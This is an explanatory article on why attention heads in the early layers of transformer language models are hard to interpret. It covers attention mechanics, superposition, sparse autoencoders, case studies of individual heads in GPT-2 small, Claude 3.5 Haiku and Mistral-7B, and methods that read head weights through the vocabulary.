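# Why attention in the early layers of language models is hard to interpret

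## How attention layers work and how early and late ones seem to differ

A language model predicts how a text continues. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network in which two types of layer alternate. Attention layers move information between the words of the text, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at each word separately. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what the parts of such a network compute. Each attention layer contains several attention heads that operate in parallel, and researchers usually study the layer in terms of these heads. They have named some heads after what they do. An induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Potter" after "Harry" when "Harry Potter" has already appeared in the text, and a name-mover head copies a person's name to where it belongs in the sentence.

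Researchers commonly observe that many of the heads with such names are in the middle and late layers, while many early heads seem diffuse and have no agreed name. However, some studies find early heads easier to interpret. Every later layer works on the output of the early layers, so an account of a model that starts at the middle layers leaves the inputs to those layers unexplained.

### One attention head, step by step

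A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers, and keeps one running vector at each token position from then on. This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its own result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself. Whatever a layer adds stays there until some later layer subtracts it, so a head in layer 9 can pick up something that layer 0 wrote. (Most papers count layers from zero, which makes layer 0 the first.)

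Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. A head has four weight matrices, called query, key, value and output. From $x_i$ it computes a query, $q_i = W_Q x_i$, and from each position $j$ that it can read it computes a key, $k_j = W_K x_j$. In a GPT-style model a head can read only its own position and earlier ones. The score measures how well a query matches a key:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

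Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, often 64 or 128. The division by its square root, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, include in their version of the formula, keeps scores from growing with the size of the head. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

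$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

These weights are the attention pattern. Finally the head computes a value vector $W_V x_j$ at each position, averages the value vectors using the weights, and multiplies the result by the output matrix:

$$\text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V x_j$$

The layer adds the outputs of all its heads to the residual stream.

Suppose a head is processing the last token of "Dogs bark loudly" and its scores for the three tokens are (4, 0, 0). The exponentials are about 54.6, 1 and 1, and dividing by their sum gives weights of about (0.96, 0.02, 0.02). In this sharp pattern, the head's output is almost entirely what it extracts from "Dogs", and an observer who sees this in many sentences may guess that the head attends to the subject. If the scores are instead (0.5, 0.2, 0), the weights are (0.43, 0.32, 0.26) after rounding. The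 output is then a blend of all three tokens, and an observer can't point to a single token as its source.

Researchers usually measure this spread by entropy, $-\sum_j A_{ij} \ln A_{ij}$. The entropy is about 0.18 for the sharp pattern and 1.08 for the diffuse one. The maximum for three tokens is about 1.10, when all the weights are equal.

Softmax makes patterns harder to read than the example suggests because the weights must sum to 1. Deleting "Dogs" from the first case leaves scores of (0, 0), which give weights of (0.5, 0.5). The head has not changed, but its pattern has gone from sharp to flat because the token it matches is missing. So a flat pattern on some text is weak evidence that a head has no definite function.

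### Where a head reads and what it copies

The four matrices of a head combine into two. Substituting the definitions into the score gives $s_{ij} = x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K x_j / \sqrt{d}$, so the query and key matrices affect where the head attends only through the product $W_Q^{\top} W_K$, which Elhage and colleagues call the QK circuit. The value and output matrices affect the output only through the product $W_O W_V$, the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to. To justify treating the two circuits separately, they propose a thought experiment in which one runs the model, records every attention pattern, and then runs it again with those patterns frozen. If the model has no MLP layers, everything in the second run is a linear function of the tokens.

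The separation between the QK and OV circuits causes errors. One head in a model with a single attention layer can learn that "keep" earlier in the text makes "mind" likely after "in", and "bay" likely after "at". The QK circuit makes both "in" and "at" attend back to "keep". But the OV circuit copies the same information from "keep" in both cases, so the head must also raise the chance of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors when they read the weights of small models.

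Attention heads in early layers have inputs that are easier to interpret, while those in late layers have outputs that are easier to interpret. In layer 0, the residual stream holds only the token and, in many designs, its position, so one can write the QK circuit as a table with a score for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion entries, but each entry has a plain meaning. From layer 1 on, the stream also contains whatever earlier layers have added, so the token at a position may be a poor guide to what a head reads there. The last layers write to the stream just before the model turns it into predictions of the next token, so one can often translate their output directly into words. Much of what an early head writes passes through many more layers before that step.

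### Features and superposition

A feature is a direction in the residual stream that stands for one property of the text, such as "is written in French". Basic features are low-level ones, for instance the identity of a token, its position or its part of speech. In the simplest model the vector at a position is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly the feature is present:

$$x = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_n w_n$$

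*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this model to define superposition as storing more features than the vector has dimensions. The features' directions then cannot all be at right angles to each other, so some must overlap.

For example, superposition can fit three features, A, B and C, into two dimensions as arrows of length 1, each at 120 degrees to the others. If only A is present, with strength 1, reading along A gives 1, and reading along B or C gives −0.5. The −0.5 is interference, which arises only because the directions aren't perpendicular. Setting negative readings to zero removes it. But if A and B are both present with strength 1, reading along A gives 0.5, half the true value. Superposition therefore works well when features are rare enough that few of them occur at once.

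Interference also affects attempts to interpret a model from its weights. Multiplying the matrices between two features, or between a feature and a word, gives a single number for their direct connection, called a virtual weight. Some virtual weights are large only because directions overlap. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* defines interference weights as those that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

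To recover features, researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that approximates a vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They judge it by how closely the sum matches the original vector and by L0, the average number of features active at once. A lower L0 means a shorter explanation, but comparing two dictionaries by L0 makes sense only when their errors are equal.

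### Three meanings of "diffuse"

Researchers who call early attention diffuse can mean that an attention pattern covers many tokens, that one head performs many functions, or that many heads share one function. The evidence for each is different, and a head can be diffuse in one sense but quite orderly in the others.

Attention patterns that cover many tokens are the easiest to measure. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) studied BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, and found heads that put at most 10% of their attention on any one word. These heads were most common in the lower layers, and their output was roughly an unordered average of the sentence. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) found diffuse attention in roughly the first fifth of the layers of GPT-style models, though in some models only the first layer showed it. In the middle layers, many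 heads put most of their weight on the first token of the text, which is called an attention sink, and late layers attended to nearby tokens. Entropy is higher when attention is more spread out. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) used an ordinary transformer as a baseline, and its entropy was high in the early layers and low in the middle, then rose suddenly at the end. *Sparse Growing Transformer* (2026) reports nearly the same layout of entropy in two Qwen3 models of different sizes, but a different layout in a small Llama 3.2 model.

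Entropy is also a poor guide to whether a head can be interpreted. A head fixed on an attention sink has a very sharp pattern, but the value vector it reads there is close to zero, so the head adds almost nothing. Conversely, a short description can capture much of what some high-entropy heads do. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) studies six heads in layer 0 of GPT-2 small that spread their attention widely and depend only weakly on content. Gibson first split each head's attention into a preference for certain distances and a correction for the token at each position, an approximation that typically misplaced only about 5% of the attention. Gibson then replaced the six heads' joint output with a weighted sum over the surrounding tokens. Using that sum, the model's weights and a single sample text, Gibson found more than a hundred neurons in the next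 MLP that respond to the general character of a passage, including one that separates Commonwealth from American English.

A head that does several unrelated jobs is polysemantic. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes one in an early layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The head links the two tokens that make up a year (from "776" back to "1" in 1776), links the pieces of long words, and links each line break to a previous one, which helps the model keep track of line width. The three jobs form separate clusters in the head's internal vectors. A head can be polysemantic without superposition because it writes into a space of many dimensions and can put unrelated results in different parts of it. A neuron writes along a single direction, so if it has two meanings, other neurons must help tell them apart. Luger and colleagues have not determined whether their head involves superposition.

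The remaining possibility is that several heads carry out one attention behaviour together. The most direct evidence comes from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), which splits the weight matrices of a four-layer model into simple pieces. In layer 1, one query piece and one key piece together account for much of the attention to recent tokens, and both pieces span several heads. Removing the query piece sharply reduced that attention in every head that had shown it strongly.

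Attention superposition means that a layer carries out more attention behaviours than it has heads, by sharing heads among them. This is a stronger claim than saying that one behaviour extends over several heads, which can happen without superposition. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, found that about a quarter of the units in their learned replacement for attention layers extend over several heads. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, found that explanations became longer and less clear when they tied each learned feature to one head. Both results fit attention superposition, but they depend on how the trained replacements learned to represent attention. Luger and colleagues suspect that attention superposition is real, but wrote in May 2026 that they had no confirmed example of it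 in a real large language model.

### When a head counts as recognised

It is easy to name what an attention head does, but the name can be wrong. A good description should predict what the head does on text that wasn't used to write the description. For example, the head that links the parts of years seemed to cover 1000 to 1999, judging by both its attention patterns and an analysis of single examples. But when Luger and colleagues put each year into the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. Nobody would have found this limit by looking at more examples of the usual sort.

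An explanation of a head may pass a test on constructed sentences and still be incomplete. In the same model, Luger and colleagues studied a mid-layer head that seems to suppress attention between things that belong together. They wrote 185 sentences that list five cities as belonging to a country, with one foreign city among them, and the country's name attended most to the foreign city in 98% of cases. On ordinary text, the rule explained only part of what the head did. For another mid-layer head, which helps select answers to multiple-choice questions, they could not state a hypothesis precise enough to test.

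Many studies use looser standards, and their results are not interchangeable. Some check whether a person or a language model sees any pattern in a list of words. Others have a language model describe a unit, then score how well the description predicts when the unit is active. This comes closer to the standard above but does not test whether the rest of the network uses the unit. Shi and colleagues rank such claims on six levels, from the presence of a feature in the vector up to an explanation of the computation. Claims near the top require changing the feature and measuring the effect on the model's behaviour.

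### How far studies agree about early and late layers

The common observation that early attention heads are harder to interpret rests largely on studies that translate a head's weights into words. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) reports a describable pattern in 60–96% of heads in the middle and upper layers of two models, but in 20–60% of heads in the early and last layers, so the difference is not simply between early and late layers. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) also found the top words of early heads harder to interpret.

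Other methods suggest the reverse, that early layers are easier to interpret. He et al. had a language model score how understandable their learned attention units were in Pythia-160M, a small open model, and the scores fell with depth. Features from sparse autoencoders showed the same decline. He et al. suggest that later units may be more polysemantic, or that the scoring method may handle relations between distant tokens poorly. Luger et al. studied attention patterns in a much larger model and also found token-level patterns more readable in early heads than in mid-layer ones. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examined all 144 heads of GPT-2 small and found that features in layers 0 to 3 were mostly syntactic, tied to single tokens or pairs of tokens, while middle-layer features were more abstract. These early features are easy to understand, but they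 do not identify a role as easy to name as "moves names".

These results fit the asymmetry between inputs and outputs fairly well. Methods that read a head's effect on output words favour later layers, while methods that look at which tokens activate a head favour early ones. However, the studies use different models and units, and they do not all define "early" the same way. Layer 1 is close to the bottom of GPT-2 small, which has twelve layers, but it begins a quarter of the way up the four-layer model of Bushnaq and colleagues.

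### Five candidate explanations

Five explanations for why early attention is hard to interpret recur in this literature, and more than one may be true. Each must also explain why early layers are harder to interpret than late ones. Superposition, for example, could occur at every depth, so it would explain this difference only if it made interpretation harder in early layers than in late ones.

1. Early attention does broad statistical work, collecting averages over a stretch of text instead of linking particular tokens. If this is true, a simple weighted sum of the surrounding tokens should reproduce the output of many early heads and of few late ones.

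2. The tools favour late layers, because they translate a head's output into words and early heads do not write for the final prediction. In that case the gap should shrink or reverse under methods that do not go through the output vocabulary.

3. Early layers spread one relation over many heads, so that each head shows only a fragment. We should then see clearer descriptions when we analyse the heads of an early layer together, and a smaller gain from doing so in late layers.

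4. Overlapping features disturb one another, and large connections that serve no purpose hide the useful ones. If so, we should be able to remove many connections from an early layer with little harm to the model's predictions, and what remains should be easier to read.

5. Early heads respond to low-level relations that have no everyday name. Here we should find early units that follow a consistent rule, which predicts their behaviour on new text once somebody with the right vocabulary states it. Bushnaq and colleagues found a candidate in layer 1 of their model: a unit that matters mainly at verbs such as "is" after "there" or "it", as in "there is a problem" and "it is unusual", constructions that linguists call existential and expletive.

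## What early heads attend to on real text

The most direct way to study attention is to run a trained model on ordinary text and look at which tokens each head attends to. One head produces about half a million weights on a passage of 1,000 tokens, so it is hard to choose where to look. HeadVis, a tool Luger and colleagues built at Anthropic, ranks heads by simple measures and shows the passages where a chosen head attends most strongly. It can also split the attention score between two tokens into contributions from pairs of features, one feature at each token. Luger and colleagues used it for four case studies on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the one early head they studied was easier to interpret from the tokens involved than the middle-layer heads were.

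### An early head with three jobs

The early head links the parts of years, the parts of long words, and successive line breaks. Anthropic researchers had previously studied it only for line breaks, where it helps work out the width of the current line using character counts from heads in the previous layer. Luger and colleagues noticed the other two behaviors when they looked at ordinary text. In both, the head links the pieces of something the tokenizer has split. For example, in "interpretability" it attends from "ability" back to "interpret".

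Tokens that look different can produce similar vectors inside a head, so what looks like three jobs might be one operation. To check this, Luger and colleagues collected the query, key and output vectors for the token pairs that produced the head's largest outputs. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Years, word pieces and line breaks formed separate clusters in all three sets of vectors. They treat this as a strong hint, not proof, because directions with high variance may not affect the attention score. A better test, which they have not done, would be to construct three heads that each do one job and together reproduce the original head.

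The examples and features don't explain why the head stops attending strongly for years after 1986. The tokenizer splits 1987 through 1999 the same way as the earlier years. The features behind the score also suggest that a feature for the token "1" matches a feature for the three digits that follow it, a rule that should cover the later years too.

This head doesn't fit the simple account of early and late layers. It is early and does several unrelated jobs, yet an observer can identify all of them from the tokens, and they cover most of the examples that Luger and colleagues saw. They chose this head because its jobs separated so cleanly, so we can't infer from it how common such heads are. They also report that they found it without much searching and expect to find more.

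### Middle-layer heads that read more than the token

Induction heads become harder to interpret with depth. A literal induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token, a pattern that is easy to recognise from the tokens alone. Luger and colleagues found that early induction heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku often work this way, while those in the middle layers use looser matches. In a poem, one of these middle-layer heads attended from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The attention score came mainly from a match between a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copied the line break, as a literal induction head would. Someone looking only at the tokens would have to guess that the match was based on rhyme. Luger and colleagues also found looser induction heads that match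 words across languages, opposites, or kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle".

The head that helps to select answers to multiple-choice questions was even harder to interpret. None of the passages in which it attended most strongly contained a multiple-choice question, and its vectors formed a continuous cloud with no clusters. Features gave a better idea of what it does. In every example that Luger and colleagues examined, the head copied content from the token it attended to. It chose that token by matching a feature for "this content is relevant" with one for "the model is about to produce such content". The content could be a correct answer, a sentiment label or something in a dialogue, and the features were different in each case. These features are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. In the line-width head, by contrast,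 the features with the largest virtual weights to a year feature were all about years. Luger and colleagues therefore guess, from a handful of examples, that the answer-selection head does one very general job.

Their last case, the head that attends from a country to the one city in a list that is not in that country, shows most clearly why tokens can be a poor guide in the middle layers. Cosine similarities help explain how the head works. They are 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have a slightly positive similarity, 0.17 on average. After the query and key matrices act, this similarity is −0.47, while the similarity between a country and cities in other countries is close to zero. The head therefore gives a country's own cities low scores, and softmax shifts the attention to the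 foreign one.

In an ordinary passage, however, the same head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. The two words have no evident connection. The passage described a trip to Zambia and had earlier mentioned Chikumbuso, a Zambian nonprofit. Luger and colleagues found another head, in an earlier layer, that attended from "a" to "Chikumbuso" and wrote features for Zambia at the position of "a", which the later head then read. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the weight to 0.08, as this account predicts. The median weight for the other African countries was 0.27, well above 0.08 but well below 0.87, so something particular to Ivory Coast probably contributes too.

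Luger and colleagues report that token patterns are typically less readable in middle-layer heads, but this is an impression from browsing, not a count. The reason applies beyond their sample, since by the middle layers even the token "a" may carry information about Zambia. This fits the second candidate explanation, that common tools favour late layers, because early heads become easier to interpret than later ones when one looks at the tokens a head reads instead of the words it promotes.

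### Positional kernels and a bag of recent words

Some early attention really is broad, and the best evidence comes from the six heads in layer 0 of GPT-2 small that Gibson studied. The analysis depends on separating the effect of position from the effect of content. In layer 0 of this model, the residual stream is the sum of a vector for the token and a vector for its position. The score that a head at position $n$ gives to an earlier position $i$ is then roughly a sum of a position part and a token part, and the exponential in softmax turns this sum into a product:

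$$e^{s_{ni}} \approx p_i\, c_i$$

Here $p_i$ depends on position and $c_i$ on the token. Gibson defines the positional kernel as the pattern the head would have if every token were the same:

$$\pi_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \le n} p_j}$$

The actual attention pattern is the kernel, reweighted by content:

$$A_{ni} \approx \frac{\pi_i\, c_i}{\sum_{j \le n} \pi_j\, c_j}$$

Suppose the kernel over three tokens is (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) and the last token is a keyword whose content factor is 2, while the others have a factor of 1. The products are 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0, and dividing by their sum gives weights of about (0.13, 0.20, 0.67).

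Gibson found three common kernel shapes in GPT-2 small: local (covering about the last five tokens), slowly decaying, and nearly uniform. Layer 0 contains all three. Heads 3, 4 and 7 have local kernels and help join the pieces of words. Heads 1 and 5 attend mainly to earlier copies of the current token. The role of head 11 is uncertain. In the other six heads (0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10), the kernel decays roughly exponentially over about 50 tokens, and content has only a weak effect.

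For these six, the denominator in the last formula is almost constant, which makes the heads simple to describe. The denominator is an average of content factors over many tokens. If those factors vary independently with variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the average is $\sigma^2 \sum_j \pi_j^2$. A kernel spread evenly over $m$ tokens gives $\sum_j \pi_j^2 = 1/m$, so averaging over 50 tokens reduces the typical fluctuation about sevenfold. Replacing the denominator with a constant $N$ turns the head into a plain weighted sum:

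$$\text{output}_n \approx \sum_{i \le n} \pi_i\, u(x_i), \qquad u(x_i) = \frac{c_i\, W_O W_V x_i}{N}$$

With the token at position $n$ held fixed, the vector $u(x_i)$ depends only on the token at position $i$. Because the six heads have similar kernels, one can also add their vectors and store a single combined vector for each token in the vocabulary. The result is close to a bag of words, a record of which words have occurred without their order, except that recent words count for more.

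Gibson tested this account by using it to predict how neurons in the next MLP would behave. The combined vectors show how much each token in the vocabulary should raise or lower the activation of each of the 3,072 neurons. For about 100 neurons, at least one token had a predicted effect above a chosen threshold. For most of these, the tokens with the largest effects shared a topic, a language or a tone, such as astronomy, cooking or Spanish. Gibson then ran the model on texts with and without the predicted property and compared the real activations with the predicted ones. For a neuron that responds to religious writing, the prediction roughly tracked the activation and was usually right about whether the neuron was active, but individual values were off by about 0.5. Much of the error probably comes from treating the current token as always "the", since the query changes with the current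 token. Whether the error matters depends on whether later layers use the exact values.

Studying heads and neurons through their strongest examples can mislead, as it did for the neuron that separates Commonwealth from American English. The texts that activate this neuron most are price lists full of "£" signs, and an automated method given only such texts described it as a detector of countries and financial amounts. The predicted effects of single tokens describe the neuron better, since "colour", "labour" and "defence" push its activation one way and "color", "labor" and "defense" push it the other. This mistake is especially likely wherever early heads compute averages, because a neuron whose input is a running average will always respond most to text that repeats the token that activates it most.

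The result strongly supports the first candidate explanation, broad statistical work, for one layer of one model. That explanation also requires few late heads to behave in the same way, which the experiment did not test. Kernels of all three shapes occur throughout GPT-2 small. Layer 1 has many broad ones, including several heads that attend almost purely by position, while local kernels are common in layers 2 and 3. The induction heads in layer 5 have nearly uniform kernels, which suits a head that must find a match wherever it occurs. Their patterns are sharp all the same, because content has a strong effect. So a broad kernel leads to diffuse attention only when content matters little. (Kernels beyond layer 0 are also less certain, since Gibson estimated them by averaging the keys at each position over about 500 texts.)

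The six heads also give some support to the third explanation, that early layers spread one job over many heads. One list of token vectors describes all six, much as a single pair of weight pieces accounts for recent-token attention across several heads in the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. But each of Gibson's heads follows the averaging rule by itself, so someone who studied only one of them would still find a readable pattern.

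### A survey of every head in GPT-2 small

Case studies can't show how typical a head is. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* surveys all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, which co-author Robert Krzyzanowski inspected by hand. The team trained one sparse autoencoder on each attention layer, using the outputs of the layer's twelve heads joined into one long vector. Each feature is a direction in the space of these vectors, and the length of a head's segment of that direction indicates how much the head contributes to the feature. For each head, Krzyzanowski looked for a common theme among the ten features with the largest share from that head. The table gives the main findings, with head 0.1 meaning head 1 in layer 0. The last column comes from a separate check of 30 randomly chosen features per layer.

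| Layer | Typical features | Example of a head | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Single tokens, pairs of tokens, narrow topics such as cars | 0.1: six of the ten features respond to variants of "of" | 97% |
| 1 | Roman numerals, pairs of tokens, particular nouns | 1.5: sequences or pairs | 87% |
| 2–3 | Short phrases, entities such as courts and governments | 2.3: phrases after words such as "both" or "every" | 97%, 77% |
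| 4 | Active verbs, descriptions, the previous token | 4.11: the previous token | 97% |
| 5–6 | Induction, active verbs, local topics | 5.5: induction | 80%, 77% |
| 7–8 | Reasons and justifications, time and distance | 8.1: copies prepositions | 70%, 60% |
| 9–10 | Specific concepts, counterfactuals, tense | 9.9: copies names | 77%, 80% |
| 11 | Grammatical adjustments, completions of pairs | 11.3: long-range context | 63% |

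Early features were thus among the easiest to understand. Among whole heads, Krzyzanowski had the most trouble with those in layers 5 and 6, apart from the induction heads. Thirty features per layer is a small sample, so the gap between 97% and 60% is informative but the gap between 77% and 87% is not. The readable features in layer 0 also seem to leave something out. They preserved 99% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions on ordinary text, but when the team used them in place of the layer's real output on sentences where the model must choose between two names, the model's preference for the right name dropped noticeably.

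*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* also uses the survey to estimate how many heads are polysemantic, giving the figure as "at least 90%" in the abstract and "about 90%" in the body. Both come from one count, in which all ten features were closely related in 14 of the 144 heads. The other 130 heads, or 90.3%, seem to do at least two different things. Some of those 130 may still have a describable function, since eight had only one or two features that did not fit the theme and four had exactly two themes.

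The count of polysemantic heads could be too low or too high. Ten features per head may miss a less prominent second job. Krzyzanowski also classed head 5.10 as polysemantic because its ten features respond to unrelated topics, although one could call it a general topic head. It is therefore safer to say "about 90%". The 14 heads that may have a single job include some in layers 1, 2 and 3. The team confirmed only one polysemantic head without using the autoencoder, head 10.2, which is in a late layer. Removing it did more damage than removing any other head in that layer on two unrelated tasks, copying a digit from earlier in the text and completing a web address.

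The most complete account of a head with one main function also concerns a late layer. *Copy Suppression* studies head 10.7 of GPT-2 small. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, this head makes that token less likely, which corrects a tendency to copy too readily. This mechanism explains 76.9% of the head's impact. It also explains why earlier studies of narrow tasks found heads that seemed to make the wrong answer more likely. Only one layer comes after this head, so researchers can measure its effect on the predictions almost directly. They can't do that for a head in layer 0, so the contrast between this head and early heads is weak evidence that early heads are inherently messier.

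### Measurements on larger models

Many newer measurements average over a whole layer, and they disagree about early attention. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that in Llama-2-7B, layers 0 and 1 attend mainly to recent tokens, while deeper layers concentrate on the first token of the text. *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that attention was most spread out in layer 1, but several layers from 7 to 10 also ranked near the top. The heads in layer 1 also differed a good deal from one another. In a layer like GPT-2's layer 0, which mixes local, averaging and duplicate-finding heads, the average may describe none of the heads.

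Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues studied how attention changes with the input in Pythia-410M, a small open model. The spread of attention in the early layers barely changed between prompts that produced strong attention sinks and prompts that produced weak ones, while attention to the sink in the middle layers varied a lot. One would expect this if early heads gather averages in the same way for every text, but it is only indirect evidence, since a head can attend to quite different tokens while the spread stays the same.

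Broad attention also occurs in late layers when a model has to summarize its input there. *What Does BERT Look At?* reports that in BERT's last layer, a special token at the start of the text attends very widely. BERT was trained to use the vector at that token to judge whether one passage follows another, so the vector had to combine information from the whole input. This suggests that broad attention depends on what the result is used for rather than on depth itself.

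The largest census of individual heads found little difference between depths. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, recorded all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on 100 excerpts from four novels, each 2,048 tokens long. He excluded attention to sinks, which took 60% of the total, and sorted the rest into twelve operations, such as attending to the previous token, to content words more than 64 tokens back, or to the token after an earlier copy of the current one. He classed 1,005 heads as diffuse mixtures of these operations, and the median head gave only 23% of its remaining attention to its main operation. The mix hardly varied with depth; attention within the last 64 tokens, for example, made up 48–57% in every group of layers.

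These numbers depend on how finely one divides the operations. When Oskin merged the twelve operations into four families, 191 heads were reclassified as almost purely local. A head that attends smoothly to the last 30 tokens counts as a mixture under the fine division but as a single type under the coarse one. The census therefore can't show that Mistral's heads lack a definite function, but it is evidence against the idea that diffuse attention occurs only in early layers.

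Oskin also tested which heads attend to text that helps to forecast the next token. For each operation, he took the heads that performed it most and turned their attention into simple rules, such as copying whatever followed the current token in the passage they attended to. The useful heads were in the middle and late layers, with 37 of the best 40 in layers 15–22 or 25–31 of the model's 32. Heads in layer 0 attended to distant commas, articles and line breaks more than other heads did, but rules based on this attention added almost nothing to the forecasts. Oskin concludes that the model doesn't use what this attention carries, and that it only absorbs weight that softmax has to put somewhere. The test can't show this, because a head that collects a bag of words for the next MLP would also fail when the words it averages don't include the next one. The test favours late heads for the same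 reason that translating outputs into words does.

### What an attention pattern leaves out

Two heads can have nearly the same attention pattern for different reasons. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 of GPT-2 small both attend mainly to the previous token. Head 2.2 gives higher scores to later positions and a lower score to any token that matches the current one, including the current token itself. Since a head can't attend to tokens after the current one, the previous token gets the highest score. Head 4.11 instead reads a signal that earlier heads have written to mark the previous token. Averaging the position information in the residual stream over groups of ten positions badly disrupts head 2.2 but barely affects head 4.11.

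The induction heads 5.1 and 5.5 differ in a similar way. Both attend to the token that followed an earlier match, but *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* found that head 5.1 mostly needs at least two matching tokens in a row. Replacing one of the matching tokens so that only one still matched reduced head 5.1's average attention to the expected token from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still gave that token 0.43.

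A sharp pattern may also have little to do with the words in the text. The first MLP of Llama 3 8B normally adds a far larger vector at the opening token than at other positions. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed that vector, the share of heads in the affected layers that used the opening token as an attention sink fell from at least 85% to zero. Competition between tokens is also hard to see. A head could follow the rule "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" by scoring A higher. Luger and colleagues examined one pair of tokens at a time and note that they would have missed any such rule.

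An attention pattern also doesn't show whether the rest of the network uses what a head copies. In layers 0 and 8 of Mistral-7B, Oskin took the attention that heads gave to sinks and spread it evenly over the last 64 tokens. This harmed the model's predictions more than removing the heads did, so the large weights on the sinks had been keeping the heads' output small. To learn whether the network uses attention that does carry information, one has to change the head's output and see what happens downstream. Gibson's comparison shows that neurons in the next MLP respond to a bag of recent words much as the six heads' weights predict, but it doesn't show how much the model's predictions depend on those neurons.

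## Reading attention weights through words

A head's attention pattern depends on the input text, but its weights are the same for every text. Researchers can therefore translate the weights directly into words. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) shows how to do this for every weight matrix in a transformer. The argument that early heads are hard to interpret rests largely on such translations, so it matters whether they are equally reliable for early and late layers.

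### From a matrix to a list of words

A language model's embedding matrix supplies the vector that each input token starts with, and its unembedding matrix turns the final vector at a position into a score for every possible next token. GPT-2 uses the same matrix, $E$, for both, an arrangement known as tied embeddings. $E$ has one column per token, so multiplying any vector $x$ in the residual stream by $E^{\top}$ gives one score per token. A researcher then reads off the ten or so tokens with the highest scores.

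Applying $E$ to both sides of a head's two circuits gives two tables:

$$T_{QK} = E^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K E, \qquad T_{OV} = E^{\top} W_O W_V E$$

Each entry in the first table measures how strongly one token attends to another, and each entry in the second measures how much attending to one token promotes another as a prediction.

The first table is close to what a head in layer 0 really computes. For later layers Dar and colleagues rely on an algebraic identity. Suppose a matrix $E'$ undoes the translation, so that $E'E^{\top}x = x$. Then

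$$x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j = (E^{\top}x_i)^{\top}\left(E'^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K E'\right)(E^{\top}x_j)$$

The head's score is therefore the same whether it is computed from the model's own vectors or from their word scores. This holds at every depth, but a person may not be able to make sense of the word scores. In practice, Dar and colleagues use $E$ in place of $E'$ because an exact inverse works well only with all 50,000 or so word scores. A person reads just the top few, and in GPT-2 medium those few represent a vector better with $E$. Dar and colleagues also leave out biases and layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each layer.

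The tables are far too large to read, so one has to break them into pieces. Dar and colleagues cut a head into one piece per dimension, each with its own pair of word lists. These pieces are somewhat arbitrary, because rotating all of a head's queries and keys together changes every piece but leaves every attention score the same. Singular value decomposition removes most of this freedom. It writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

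$$W_O W_V = \sum_{k} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}$$

Each part takes the input's component along $v_k$, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_k$, and writes the result along $u_k$. The $u_k$ are perpendicular to one another, as are the $v_k$, and the parts are ordered from largest singular value to smallest. A head with 64 dimensions has at most 64 parts. Translating each $u_k$ into words gives one list of words for each direction the head can write along.

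### What the lists show at different depths

In 2022, researchers applied this method to GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, and found clear themes in late heads. One head in layer 22 had separate lists for writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. Another head in the same layer had a direction with fire at one end and ice at the other. Removing this direction from the head made the model less likely to predict "fire" where that word fit the prompt, while removing other directions had much less effect. The first and largest direction of a head was usually uninformative, with a list of very common words.

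The lists became less clear in layers closer to the input, and by about layer 5 most of them had no evident meaning. The exceptions were often based on form, such as lists of adverbs ending in "-ly", pronouns, numbers, punctuation or fragments of split words. In many other early lists, the words were only loosely related, like those one might expect in a sports report.

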